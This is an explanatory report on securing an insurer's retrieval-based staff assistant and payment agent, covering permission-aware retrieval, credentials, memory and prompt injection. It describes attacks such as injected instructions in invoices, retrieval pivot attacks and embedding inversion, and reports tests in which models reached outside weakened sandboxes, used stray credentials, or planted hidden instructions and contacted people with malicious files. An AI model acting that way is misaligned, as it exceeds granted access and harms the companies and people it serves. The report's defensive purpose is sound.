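Date filters don't resolve conflicts between kinds of document. A regional team may have its own crib sheet, with no edition or date, that still gives the 60-day limit. Xu and colleagues describe experimental systems that give more weight to credible sources, and the insurer could rank policy wordings above manuals and manuals above team notes. Correcting or deleting the crib sheet would be better still, because handlers also read it directly. When two retrieved passages give different numbers, the assistant can show both and send the conflict to the owners.

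Duplicates can also keep the current clause out of the search results. If six teams have each saved a copy of the 2024 wording, those copies can fill all five places. They undermine permissions too, since restricting one copy leaves the others open. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) reports a vendor's finding that duplicate, stale and ownerless records make oversharing worse. Software can easily remove exact copies. Near-copies need more care, because the two genuine editions of the policy also differ very little.

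### Personal data and what embeddings reveal

The GDPR's rule against using more personal data than the purpose requires (data minimisation) is easy to apply to the staff assistant. Staff ask it about rules, and answering them almost never requires information about a named customer. Claim files can stay out of its index, since the payment agent accesses them through the claims database.

Personal data also get into documents by accident. A claims manual might include a real customer's complaint letter as a worked example. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) note that people put names, phone numbers and case details into documents without realising that a system will later index them. Software can find and mask such details before indexing, but it will miss some. If, for illustration, the approved collections contain 20,000 such details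 and the software catches 98%, 400 remain. Even with the name masked, the customer may be identifiable if the letter describes a fire at the only bakery in a village.

Turning text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, does not make it anonymous. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes embedding inversion, an attack that reconstructs the original data from its embedding. Bodea and colleagues also warn against the belief that embeddings disguise what they encode. They found no paper in their review that discussed protecting the original passages stored with the embeddings. Those passages may be the bigger weakness for the insurer, because an intruder who copies the whole index can read them directly. The index needs the same access limits and encryption as the most sensitive file in it, and so do the embeddings if the insurer stores them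 separately.

### Deleting a document everywhere

Suppose the customer whose letter is in the manual asks the insurer to erase it. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data the company needs for legal claims, none of which applies here. An employee deletes the letter from the shared folder, but the assistant can still quote it because the index has its own copy.

With passages of 512 tokens that overlap by 64, a 3,000-token letter becomes seven passages, each with an embedding. The software has to find all seven by the document's identifier and remove them from the similarity search and the keyword search. Other copies are easier to forget:

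- **Cached answers.** Many systems save answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. Each saved answer needs a record of the documents behind it, or nobody can tell which ones to delete.
- **Logs and conversation histories.** Bodea and colleagues warn that later searches may retrieve stored answers, or that people without permission may read them. Logs that record passage identifiers instead of full text are much easier to clean.
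- **Test copies.** A developer may have copied 5,000 documents to try out a different passage size, and may have left the company since.
- **Backups.** The insurer can let old backups lapse on a schedule, but it needs a list of deletions to repeat if it ever restores one.

After the deletion, someone should search for a distinctive phrase from the letter and confirm that the search returns nothing. The same procedure is useful when no personal data are involved. If the insurer corrects an error in a manual but doesn't clear the cached answers, staff will keep receiving the old advice.

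### Who can change the collection

Anyone who can edit an indexed document can change what the assistant tells 3,000 staff. If 400 people can edit the claims manuals, one of them could alter the limit for empty homes from 30 days to 60, by mistake or to help a friend's claim. A careless edit to the metadata, such as a wrong date, can also hide the 2026 edition from every search.

Researchers have studied attacks of this kind more than ways to stop them at the source. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 papers on attacks and found that 42 cover attacks that begin with material placed in the collection. Of 56 papers on defences, only four concentrate on protecting the collection. These counts don't show how often anyone tampers with a real company's documents, but they do suggest that the insurer shouldn't expect a filter further along to catch a bad passage. Many such filters look for text that seems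 out of place, so they can miss a false passage that is fluent and plausible.

Source approval limits where documents can come from. The insurer's index could read only from a published library that the owners and a few deputies can write to, while the 400 staff propose edits in a separate drafts area. Customers' letters, repair invoices and web pages would stay out of the shared collection, whatever they contain. Excluding them also removes one route for prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text in a document for an instruction.

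In change review, a second person compares the old and new text before the new version enters the index. Software can highlight the differences, let spelling corrections through without review, and send the owner any change that affects a number, a date or an access list. Reviewing 100 changes a week at five minutes each takes about eight hours. Review also delays urgent corrections, so owners need a way to publish them immediately and have them checked the next day.

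Some bad edits will still get through. The insurer should keep every earlier version, along with the name of whoever changed it, and record which passages the system used for each answer. When a handler reports the 60-day limit, the owner can then trace it to the edited manual, restore the previous text and find everyone else who received the same advice. These measures help little if the owner made the edit and a subordinate reviewed it, so someone from another team should review changes to documents that determine what customers are paid.

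## Enforcing each user's permissions during retrieval

Even with the fraud files kept out, the index contains documents that some employees may not read. The insurer's 40,000 approved documents include a guide to handling redundancies that only managers and personnel staff may open. When a claims handler asks how much notice the company gives before a redundancy, that guide may match the question better than the staff handbook does. As with the fraud memo, the search ranks the guide by relevance, regardless of who is asking. Early products offered little protection against this, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the first releases of several databases for embeddings had no authentication.

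Permission-aware retrieval returns only passages that the people concerned may read. Arceo and Narsing write the rule for a single user as a set:

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u,d) = \text{permit}\}$$

*D* is the collection, *q* the question and *θ* a relevance threshold. The policy *P* takes a user *u* and a document *d* and returns either permit or deny. A document has to pass both the relevance test and the policy test. The redundancy guide might score 0.97 for relevance, but *P*(handler, guide) = deny, so no part of it may go into the prompt.

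Under this rule, the insurer's search must return the five best passages among those the handler may read. A system that finds the best five overall and then removes the forbidden ones will often return fewer, and sometimes none.

### Where to put the check

Filtering after the search is the easiest method to add to an existing system. Suppose an agency worker who helps out after storms may read 10% of the passages, and that permission has nothing to do with relevance. The search returns its top five and the filter removes whatever the worker may not read. On average, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 passages remain. The chance that none remains is

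$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.59$$

In 59% of searches, the assistant has no passages to answer from, even if the collection holds plenty that the worker may read and that answer the question. Fetching more candidates helps, but the system would need to fetch 89 to have a 95% chance of keeping at least five, and roughly ten times as many for someone who may read only 1% of the passages.

Real permissions depend on the subject. The 10% that the worker can read probably includes the manual on storm claims, so questions about storm damage would lose few passages. Questions about notice periods or pay would lose nearly all of them, because restricted documents rank above the staff handbook and fill the top places.

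Checking permissions late is also far riskier than checking them early, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems. The survey cites an experiment in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. This can happen even when the filter works, because a re-ranking model or a log may receive the forbidden passages before the filter removes them.

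A second method is to build a separate index for each group of people with the same permissions. The software then searches only the indexes the user is allowed to read. This suits material that only one team may read, such as the fraud files. It becomes awkward when groups overlap, because twelve groups can combine into 4,095 different access lists. Even if the insurer uses only forty of those, it has to keep forty indexes up to date and merge their results. Arceo and Narsing add that if every group has its own copy of the whole system, costs grow with the number of groups instead of with use.

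The insurer would do better to filter during the search. The system gets the user's groups from the company's sign-in service and sends them to the database with the question. The database then ranks only the passages whose access list includes one of those groups, so the agency worker gets the best five passages from the 10% they can read. The same filter can also use the policy date to separate the 2024 edition from the 2026 one. Not every database can do this, so the insurer should check before buying one.

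Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, recommend keeping passages, embeddings and access lists in one database that enforces the permission filter itself, so that programmers can't forget to apply it. In their simulation, a bug in separate filtering code leaked documents in 2 of 1,000 queries, while the single database leaked none. They designed the bug themselves, so the 0.2% rate doesn't show how often real code leaks. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes more experimental schemes that alter the embeddings so that a question matches only documents under the same policy. The insurer has little reason to try them while an ordinary filter works.

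After the filtered search, the system can check permissions again for the five passages it found. It looks up their live access lists where the documents are filed and drops any passages the user may no longer read. This catches cases where the index's copy of a list is out of date, and five lookups add little work.

### How well the check works

Arceo and Narsing published an experiment on such checks in May 2026. They invented finance, engineering and legal tenants, meaning departments or companies whose data must stay separate on a shared system. Each tenant had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in topics. The researchers tested four configurations, with and without the permission check and with the agent's cycle of tool calls running on either the user's side or the server. They sent each configuration 300 ordinary questions and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance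 user asking for engineering documents.

The check reduced the share of probes that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. The probes were designed to request another tenant's data, so these results don't show how often everyday questions would leak. In a separate test that used artificial embeddings and gave tenants very similar documents, 52% of queries leaked without the check.

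They also sent 90 prompt injections, which were written to make the system break its rules. Without the check, between 62% and 80% of these retrieved another tenant's data, and with it none did. A prompt's wording can change what a model does, but it has no effect on a rule that only compares a user's groups with a document's label.

The check worked equally well on the user's side and on the server. But a user who controls the program could make it skip the check, so the insurer should run it on the server. Moving the whole cycle there added about three seconds to each answer in this experiment. The check itself added about 19 milliseconds: 14 to confirm the user's identity, 5 to find the right store and less than 1 to apply the policy. The rented model took three to seven seconds to write an answer, so no handler would notice the check's 19 milliseconds.

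Arceo and Narsing then measured how late filtering affects recall, the share of the correct passages that a search returns. With late filtering, their search fetched five times as many candidates as it needed.

| Passages in the collection | Recall, filtering after the search | Recall, filtering inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
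| 50,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

The late filter kept forbidden text from users at every collection size, but at 50,000 passages it lost 99.8% of what the search should have found. This is worse than the agency worker's case, where the result depended only on the share of passages the worker could read. Here, as the collection grew, other tenants' passages took up more of the candidate list and left less room for the permitted ones. At ten passages per document, the insurer's collection would have 400,000 passages. A demonstration with 100 passages would not show the problem at all.

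The result of zero leaks rests on four assumptions:

- The sign-in service matches each user to the right tenant.
- The system labels each document with its owner on entry, and the label never changes.
- The model may repeat anything it receives, so the check has to come before the prompt.
- The database applies the filter correctly.

If all four assumptions hold, the rule makes a leak through the search impossible, and the 300 probes mainly confirm that the code follows the rule. On their own, 300 probes without a leak would be consistent with a leak rate of up to 1%. The insurer can't meet the second assumption, because people change jobs and documents change owners. The guarantee also doesn't cover an intruder who controls the server, a dishonest administrator or anything the model learned in training.

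The tenants were also more neatly separated than the groups in a real company. Each document belonged to one of three tenants, while a document at the insurer might be open to two departments, a project team and one named auditor. A further 48 cases tested the policy rules and all gave the right result, but 48 cases can't cover many such combinations. Arceo and Narsing were also testing their own software, as is normal in the field. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers and gave only one a clean rating for independent evaluation.

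### A language model as gatekeeper

A fixed rule requires an accurate label on every document. Some researchers would rather use a language model to determine access from a written description of each role. Adding a role would then take only a paragraph of text, and nobody would have to label thousands of files.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to check each question, and later each answer, against the user's role. Because companies don't publish their confidential files, the researchers tested it on 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, in which wizards may use some spells and clerics others. They wrote 389 queries, 261 of which the system should have blocked, and compared ARBITER with a fixed filter that matched the user's role to each spell's label. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for their most accurate model.

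| | ARBITER | Fixed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| Forbidden queries let through, out of 261 | About 24 | About 5 |
| Permitted queries blocked, out of 128 | About 35 | About 32 |

The fixed filter's errors came from the search missing the right spell or the model answering from its own knowledge of a famous game, not from the rule. No model learned the insurer's unpublished redundancy guide in its general training, so leaks from a model's own knowledge should be much rarer with confidential company files.

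ARBITER let through about 9% of the forbidden queries. If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 weekly questions would lead to a file that the person asking may not read, a 9% miss rate would mean about nine disclosures a week, and the insurer can't undo the disclosure of, say, a redundancy plan. Employees can also rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance would be lower if the gatekeeper treated similar questions alike, but a determined employee will try quite different questions.

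Lorenzo and colleagues warn that even a very low miss rate may be unacceptable for classified documents or highly regulated finance. They used small models that a company can run on its own computers, and the best current models would make fewer mistakes. Even so, the insurer would be using a model to estimate something it can look up. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues more broadly that a language model can't be trusted to decide who ought to receive a document. Its design uses a fixed gate that applies a policy written by an accountable authority and never reads the user's request.

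A language model could still help with the labels by reading the personnel collection and listing the documents whose access lists look too wide. The owner of each document would then decide whether to narrow them.

### Everyone who will see the answer

The rule so far assumes that the person who asks is the only one who reads the answer. In a group chat, a shared document or an email draft, other people will read it as well. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that the system should give the model only content that everyone involved may read. If *A* is the set of people who will see the output, the policy test becomes:

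$$P(u,d) = \text{permit} \quad \text{for every } u \in A$$

Take three employees and four documents:

| Document | Claims handler | Claims manager | Personnel officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redundancy guide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guide to large claims | No | Yes | No |
| Pay scales | No | No | Yes |

When working alone, the manager can get answers from three of the documents. If the manager asks the assistant to draft an email to the handler, it may use only the claims manual. For an email to the personnel officer, it may also use the redundancy guide, but not the pay scales, because the manager can't read those.

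The same idea explains Bhatt and colleagues' rule that only people cleared for all the documents used to train a company's model may use it. Such a fine-tuned model may reveal something from any of those documents in any answer, even in a paraphrase, and no output filter can reliably trace a sentence back to the document behind it. With the four documents above, the insurer could choose between these models:

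| Training documents | Who may use the model | People × documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims manual | All three | 3 |
| Claims manual, redundancy guide | Manager, personnel officer | 4 |
| Claims manual, redundancy guide, guide to large claims | Manager | 3 |
| Claims manual, redundancy guide, pay scales | Personnel officer | 3 |

To choose among thousands of documents, Bhatt and colleagues start from each access list in use. They collect every document that all the people on that list may read, add anyone else who may read all of those documents, and multiply the number of people by the number of documents. They choose the combination with the highest score, which here gives the second model. Microsoft offers an early version of the method in Copilot Tuning. The score is a crude measure of value because it counts a canteen menu and a claims manual equally, and the researchers suggest giving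 more weight to important people and documents. Choosing the second model also leaves the handler without one, so the insurer might well prefer the first option.

The all-participants rule makes the assistant less useful as the audience grows. If each person can read 80% of the collection, and their permissions are independent, two people share access to 64% of it and six share access to 26%. Permissions within a team overlap heavily, so the loss there would be smaller. With outsiders, the loss is almost total. Customers aren't allowed to read the claims manual, so under the rule the assistant couldn't consult it while helping a handler write to a customer, although handlers consult it for that purpose every day.

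Bhatt and colleagues reply that the user may consent to the use of a document that the recipient can't read. If a person reviews the draft before it goes out, the assistant can ask them for permission. If the assistant sends messages by itself, it must leave the document out.

Having the user review the finished draft may not be enough to obtain meaningful consent. The researchers demonstrated that a malicious email can lead an assistant to disclose confidential information in a reply that its user reviews and approves. The assistant should therefore ask for consent before the model receives the document, naming both the document and the recipient ("Use the redundancy guide in an email to a claims handler?"). The user also needs the right to share the contents, not just to read them. The insurer could accept a user's consent for documents marked "internal" and require the document owner's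 agreement for anything more sensitive.

The system also has to identify the audience. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which applies a similar rule to an assistant's memory, determines the audience from the identities of the participants present instead of a manually maintained setting. For an email, the audience is everyone on the recipient list, including anyone copied in. Group chats are harder because someone who joins later can read earlier answers. The insurer could hide those answers from new members unless they pass the same permission check. It can't stop someone from copying an answer into a private message, but the same is true of ordinary documents.

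### When permissions change

The index holds a copy of each access list, which can go out of date. A stored record of a user's groups can go out of date too. Suppose the personnel officer moves to the claims department. If the system looks up the officer's groups in the sign-in service for every question, the change takes effect as soon as the sign-in service records it. If the system stores the groups at login, the officer keeps the old access until logging out.

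Changing access to documents usually takes longer. To restrict a folder of 2,000 policy wordings with 23 passages each, the system has to update 46,000 passages. If it updates them in a nightly job, a change made at nine in the morning may wait most of a day. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.5 milliseconds between updating a document's details and updating its embedding in a split system, and no gap when a single transaction updated both. For the insurer, the wait for the nightly job is a far bigger problem than that gap.

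Delays in removing access matter more than delays in granting it, because an employee who is waiting for access will complain, while one who has kept it by mistake probably won't. The system should therefore process removals first and as they happen. The second check against the live lists covers most of the remaining delay, but it doesn't protect passages that have already passed it. Arceo and Narsing warn that earlier passages can stay in a long conversation without a new check. A saved answer can also go unchecked if the assistant wrote it for a manager and then reuses it for a handler. The system should check permissions each time it uses an earlier passage or a saved answer.

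The insurer can measure the delay with a test document that contains an invented phrase, such as "the Marrowby allowance". A tester gives a test account access to the document, confirms that the assistant can explain the allowance, removes the access and then repeats the question every minute until the answers stop. The tester should do this for a change of job, a change to one document's permissions and a change to a whole folder's permissions. Each test should be run in a new conversation, in one that was already open and with a question whose answer has been saved. If the insurer sets a limit of 15 minutes, a single result of three hours is a failure, even if the average is within the limit.

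### When the access list is wrong

Permission-aware retrieval will enforce a wrong access list as strictly as a right one, which is why the insurer audited its overshared files before indexing them. When indexing documents, the software might also lose the list as it splits a document, or misread a group that contains other groups. Bhatt and colleagues leave both changing and incorrect lists for further work. One sensible precaution is to deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it, as Arceo and Narsing's software does by default, so that a passage without a list is invisible to everyone.

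The insurer can find copying errors by comparing the lists on 500 random passages with the originals every night. If 1% of the lists are wrong, one night's sample has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong list. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 39% on one night and about 97% over a week.

This comparison can't detect a list that is wrong at the source. For that, the insurer needs test accounts with the permissions of a handler, an agency worker and a manager. Document owners write 50 questions aimed at files that each account should not reach, and the test software records every passage that the search returns, whether or not it appears in the answer. Another 50 questions should cover files that the account may read, because otherwise a system that returned nothing would pass.

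### When the search follows links

As well as ranking passages, some systems record which people, companies and places each document mentions, and follow these links to related records. This helps with questions that no single document answers, but it can also bypass the permission check. Suppose a handler asks about a plumbing firm and the search finds a permitted passage that names it. If the software checks permissions only during this first search, the system can then follow the firm's name to a managers' review of its overcharging, which the handler isn't allowed to read, and add the review to the prompt.

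Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often queries retrieved unauthorised material. With filtered similarity search alone, none did. When the system also followed links, 95% of ordinary queries did so in data from an invented company with four tenants, 69.5% in a set of 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, and 8.5% in financial filings from 20 companies. The rate was higher where records had more names in common. Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared name and from that name to a forbidden record.

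These figures count the forbidden items that reached the model, so fewer would have appeared in answers. Still, a company shouldn't rely on the model to leave them out. When the software checked permission again at every step, the leaks fell to zero in all three collections, with hardly any delay. This check also depends on accurate labels. Thornton found no leaks with up to 5% of the labels wrong, while Liu and colleagues describe such defences as vulnerable once random errors affect 5% to 10% of labels.

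The insurer can test for this by inventing a firm and naming it in two documents, one that all staff may read and one that only managers may read. A tester then asks about the firm from a handler's account. The test fails if any part of the managers' document reaches the model, even if the answer doesn't mention it. The tester should then add a third document that doesn't mention the firm but shares another name with the managers' document, because the system may check permissions on the first link but not the next.

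## Limiting an agent's tools, credentials and memory

Permission checks during retrieval determine what the model can read. The payment agent also acts in several business systems, each with its own rules about who may do what. If the agent signs in to all of them with one powerful account, the systems cannot identify the employee who made the request, so they can only apply their rules to that account.

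### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to its own folder so that it could save usage statistics, and that folder also held the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler used its own permission to carry out the user's request, and no part of the system checked whether the user was allowed to change that file.

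Suppose a claims clerk at the insurer may open only the files assigned to them. While a colleague is off sick, the clerk asks the payment agent to propose £3,000 on claim 8150, one of the colleague's files. The proposal goes through because the agent's account can open all 12,000 open claims (an illustrative figure, like the others for the insurer). The request would work whether the clerk wanted to help a customer or had a brother who had made the claim, and in either case the log would show only "payment agent", not the clerk's name.

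The remedy is to allow an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task needs it:

$$E = U \cap A \cap T$$

*U* is the set of actions open to the user, *A* the set open to the agent and *T* the set that the task requires. The effective authority *E* contains only the actions that belong to all three. For the clerk, it works out like this:

| Action | Clerk may do it | Agent may do it | Task needs it | Result |
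|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose £3,000 on claim 6204, the clerk's own file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Propose £3,000 on claim 8150, the colleague's file | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Refuse claim 6204 as not covered | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Open claim 6310, another of the clerk's files, while settling claim 6204 | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

The clerk can now help with claim 8150 only after a team leader reassigns the file. If that happens 30 times a week and takes four minutes each time, the rule adds two hours of work a week.

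*T* is the hardest set to define. The model shouldn't define it, because a misleading document could make it overstate what the task needs. At the insurer, the clerk selects a claim on the screen before the model runs, and ordinary software grants access to that claim, its policy and its payment history. This wouldn't work for an agent told to "sort out my backlog", since nobody could list the necessary actions in advance. *T* would be very broad, and the other two sets would have to provide most of the limits.

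Some runs, such as one that starts when a claim arrives overnight, have no user. The software should then use the authority of the handler assigned to the claim, because leaving *U* out would bring back the confused deputy problem.

### Identities and credentials

To apply the rule, the claims database must identify which agent is calling and for whom, so the insurer should start by giving each agent its own account. Developers often run an agent under an employee's login instead, but the logs then attribute the agent's actions to the employee. They also often have an agent share one "automation" account with other programs, which means nobody can switch off one program without stopping the rest. Separate accounts take some administration, since each needs an owner and regular reviews. This is little work for two agents, but a company with 200 that spends half an hour a quarter on each will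 need 400 hours a year.

A separate account identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. Arceo and Narsing propose carrying the user's authorisation through to every tool call. One way is to use a delegated, short-lived credential. When the clerk starts on claim 6204, the sign-in service issues a digital token that lists the clerk, the agent, the claim and the permitted actions. The token expires after ten minutes, and the claims database checks it at every call. A thief could use it to access only that claim, for ten minutes at most, whereas a stolen password to a general account might give access to all 12,000 claims until somebody noticed.

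The software should attach the token after the model has written the tool call. A model that never receives a credential can't repeat it in an answer or paste it into an email.

Short-lived credentials cause interruptions. A run that lasts longer than ten minutes needs a new token, and if the sign-in service fails, the agent stops. Many older business systems accept only usernames and passwords. If the claims database is one of them, the insurer would have to put a small program in front of it to check the tokens. That program would hold the powerful password, so it would need as much protection as the database.

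### Limits inside the tools

An agent should have read-only access before it gets write access. During the first stage, when the payment agent handles 50 claims a week, it could draft its proposals as text, and a handler could type the good ones into the payment system. At two minutes each, this takes less than two hours a week. At 1,000 claims a week it would take 33 hours, so the insurer will eventually want to end this stage and should decide beforehand what results would justify ending it.

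An agent with read-only access can still leak data. If it can read claims and open any web address, it could send a customer's details to an outsider by including them in the address. The insurer therefore has to consider what the agent's tools can do in combination.

Once the agent can file proposals, the payment software enforces the charter's cap of £5,000 a claim. It must add up all the proposals on a claim, or a £9,000 payment could go through as two of £4,500. An hourly limit on proposals is useful too. A thousand proposals a week is 25 an hour over a 40-hour week. With a limit of 50 an hour, a faulty agent that produced bad proposals non-stop could file at most £250,000 worth in an hour. After a storm, claims might triple to 75 an hour and a third of them would have to wait, so someone on duty needs the authority to raise the limit for a day.

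A list of approved destinations limits where an agent can send money and information. The payment software would accept only bank accounts the insurer has already verified, and the network would let the agent connect only to the few systems it uses. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports on tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems. The institute had given the agents the access they used, so they did not break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach).

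Seventeen of the 19 actions came from one model, and a claims agent has a very different job. Still, a short list of permitted addresses would have blocked the contact with outsiders, whatever caused it. For the insurer, the main drawback would be having to verify new payees. Checking 40 a week at 15 minutes each would take ten hours, and some customers would wait longer for their plumber.

### Checks that the user's program can't skip

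Like the permission check on searches, these limits have to run on the server. In Arceo and Narsing's design, the user's program sets the query, and the server controls how the search and tool calls run. Their software checks authorisation when a request arrives, when it selects a data store or model, and when it reads from storage, so a bug in one check doesn't necessarily expose the data.

Running everything on the server reduces capacity, as well as adding the delay described earlier. With 25 requests at once and permission checks on, Arceo and Narsing's system handled 2.6 queries a second on the server, against 4.2 when the user's program ran the cycle of tool calls. The lower capacity would matter to a busy public service. The insurer's 10,000 weekly questions average only 0.07 a second over a 40-hour week, so the server could handle even an hour ten times busier than average. The server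 also can't enforce rules on tools that run on a user's own computer, so any tool that proposes payments or opens customers' files should run on the server.

Arceo and Narsing's experiments measured searches, so they don't show how well the same design controls payments or memory. The reasoning for using it there is still fairly strong, because a program can compare a claim number with a token as reliably as it can compare a user's groups with a document's label.

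Somebody has to keep track of all these limits. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing them in a single specification that lists an application's agents, tools, data sources and points of human review, together with a "behavioral envelope" of permitted actions. Separate software enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on an agent's self-restraint. A prototype demonstrates selected parts of the design, which shows that it can be built but not how many failures it would prevent in a company. For the insurer, a more immediate benefit is that the claims director could compare one file with the charter instead of searching through four systems' settings.

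### What the agent remembers

A language model does not keep a conversation between calls, so the software supplies the memory by resending earlier messages, tool results and saved notes each time. As with saved answers, resending an item doesn't automatically trigger a new permission check.

Suppose that in March an agent reads a restricted review of a plumbing firm for a manager and saves a note that the firm overcharges. In May, a clerk asks the agent about one of the firm's invoices, and the software adds the note to the prompt. The agent's answer then includes the main finding of a review the clerk can't open.

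To recheck permissions at each turn, the software has to store the sources of every item it keeps. Before each call to the model, it compares those sources with the current user's permissions and drops any item whose sources that person may no longer read. Each policy check takes less than a millisecond, so checking forty items would add less than 40 milliseconds. Rechecking can't retract an answer somebody has already read or a proposal the agent has already filed.

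Summaries are harder to recheck. When a conversation grows too long, the software often replaces the older messages with a summary, which mixes material from many documents. As with a fine-tuned model, only a person who may read all of those documents should receive the summary. If it draws on 20 documents, and the user has a 2% chance of losing access to each one in a given month, the chance that the summary has to go is

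$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

The software can write a new summary from the permitted sources only if it has kept them. Keeping them takes more storage and adds places to search when a customer asks for their data to be erased.

The insurer can also keep each user's stored memory separate. Arceo and Narsing's software builds every database query from the current user's attributes, so a clerk's query would not return notes that only managers may read. Separation also stops the agent from passing on harmless lessons to other users, such as one clerk's remark that a certain surveyor's reports always arrive late. Such lessons are better kept in the claims manual, where an owner can check them.

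The payment agent hardly needs a memory because the claim file already records what has happened. The agent can start each claim with nothing saved from the last one, which also prevents a malicious instruction in one customer's letter from affecting the next customer's claim.

### Prompt injection

The insurer keeps customers' letters and repair invoices out of the staff assistant's collection, but the payment agent has to read them. An outsider could add a sentence to an invoice telling any AI system that the claim has already passed its checks. Such a prompt injection can work because the model receives its standing instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice as text and interprets it all the same way. Developers can label the invoice as data and train the model to ignore commands inside it, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

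A filter can check a document for injections before the model reads it. Most such filters are trained models that score each text, and the insurer has to choose the score at which to block it. Honest and malicious documents can get similar scores, because a builder's honest note may include an instruction such as "please approve this urgently", and a careful attacker can write something that looks like an ordinary remark. A stricter threshold therefore blocks more attacks but also more honest letters.

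Suppose the agent reads 5,000 customer documents a week, five of which contain an injection. If the filter catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, staff get about 55 alerts a week, of which only about five are real. One injection gets through roughly every four weeks. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, as they do when a language model controls access. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. The filter is still worth having because it stops most crude attempts, but the insurer shouldn't give the agent more authority because of it.

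Limits on data and tools don't depend on recognising the attack, which is why the permission check in Arceo and Narsing's retrieval experiment stopped every injection. An injected instruction can't make the payment agent open other customers' files, because its token covers only one claim, or change the bank details, because it has no tool for that. An attacker could still get the agent to propose an inflated payment on their own claim. Approved destinations don't prevent this, because a dishonest customer's own account is a verified one. But the cap limits the loss to £5,000, and a person still has to approve the payment. Thirteen successful attacks a year would cost at most £65,000, whereas one attack on an agent with broad credentials might redirect payments on thousands of claims.

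Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. The payment agent needs the private data and must read the untrusted text, so the insurer should focus on removing any way for the agent to send information out.

It can also split the work. One model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and fills in a form with the amount, date and contractor's number. Software checks that each field has the right format, and the agent with the payment tool sees only the form. An injection could still falsify the amount, but it could no longer give the agent an instruction. This requires an extra model call for each document and loses anything that doesn't fit the form, such as a customer's explanation that a neighbour had been sleeping in the supposedly empty house.

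### When a model reaches beyond its grant

An agent may exceed its limits even if nobody attacks it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests whether they will use things outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used outside material, such as credentials or files, in 39% of more than 1,800 test scenarios. The newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which is broadly available with stricter safeguards, so the insurer might rent much the same model.

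*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test. Siren gives a model a routine software task and leaves something useful, such as a credential, just outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. The rates depend heavily on whether testers count reaching outside the sandbox or using what is found there, so a company comparing models should check which one a supplier's figure measures.

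The insurer can't multiply 3.1% by its 1,000 weekly proposals and expect 31 violations. The testers left a way out and put something tempting beyond it, and in Siren they also ran the models without the released products' safeguards. An agent with four narrow tools and a token for one claim can reach much less. But 31 could also be too low, because the insurer's agent may run on another company's model or have an unguarded password in its files that nobody knows about. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test, a problem that O’Rahilly and Kaviani examine as "evaluation awareness".

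The insurer can learn more from the differences between versions and instructions than from the rates themselves. The rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differed more than twelvefold on the same test, which is a good reason to repeat the agent's tests before any change of model. In Siren, removing instructions that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by six points at most. An instruction such as "do whatever it takes to settle the claim" could therefore make the insurer's agent reach outside more often.

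Telling the models what type of sandbox they were in and giving them six plain rules made them 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule was to stop and say so if the task needed something they had not received. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also helped. When these instructions and the tool were combined with an automatic check on each action before it ran, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. The testers had deliberately weakened every barrier, so the test can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any barrier. It does show that rules are easy to add and worth using alongside enforced limits.

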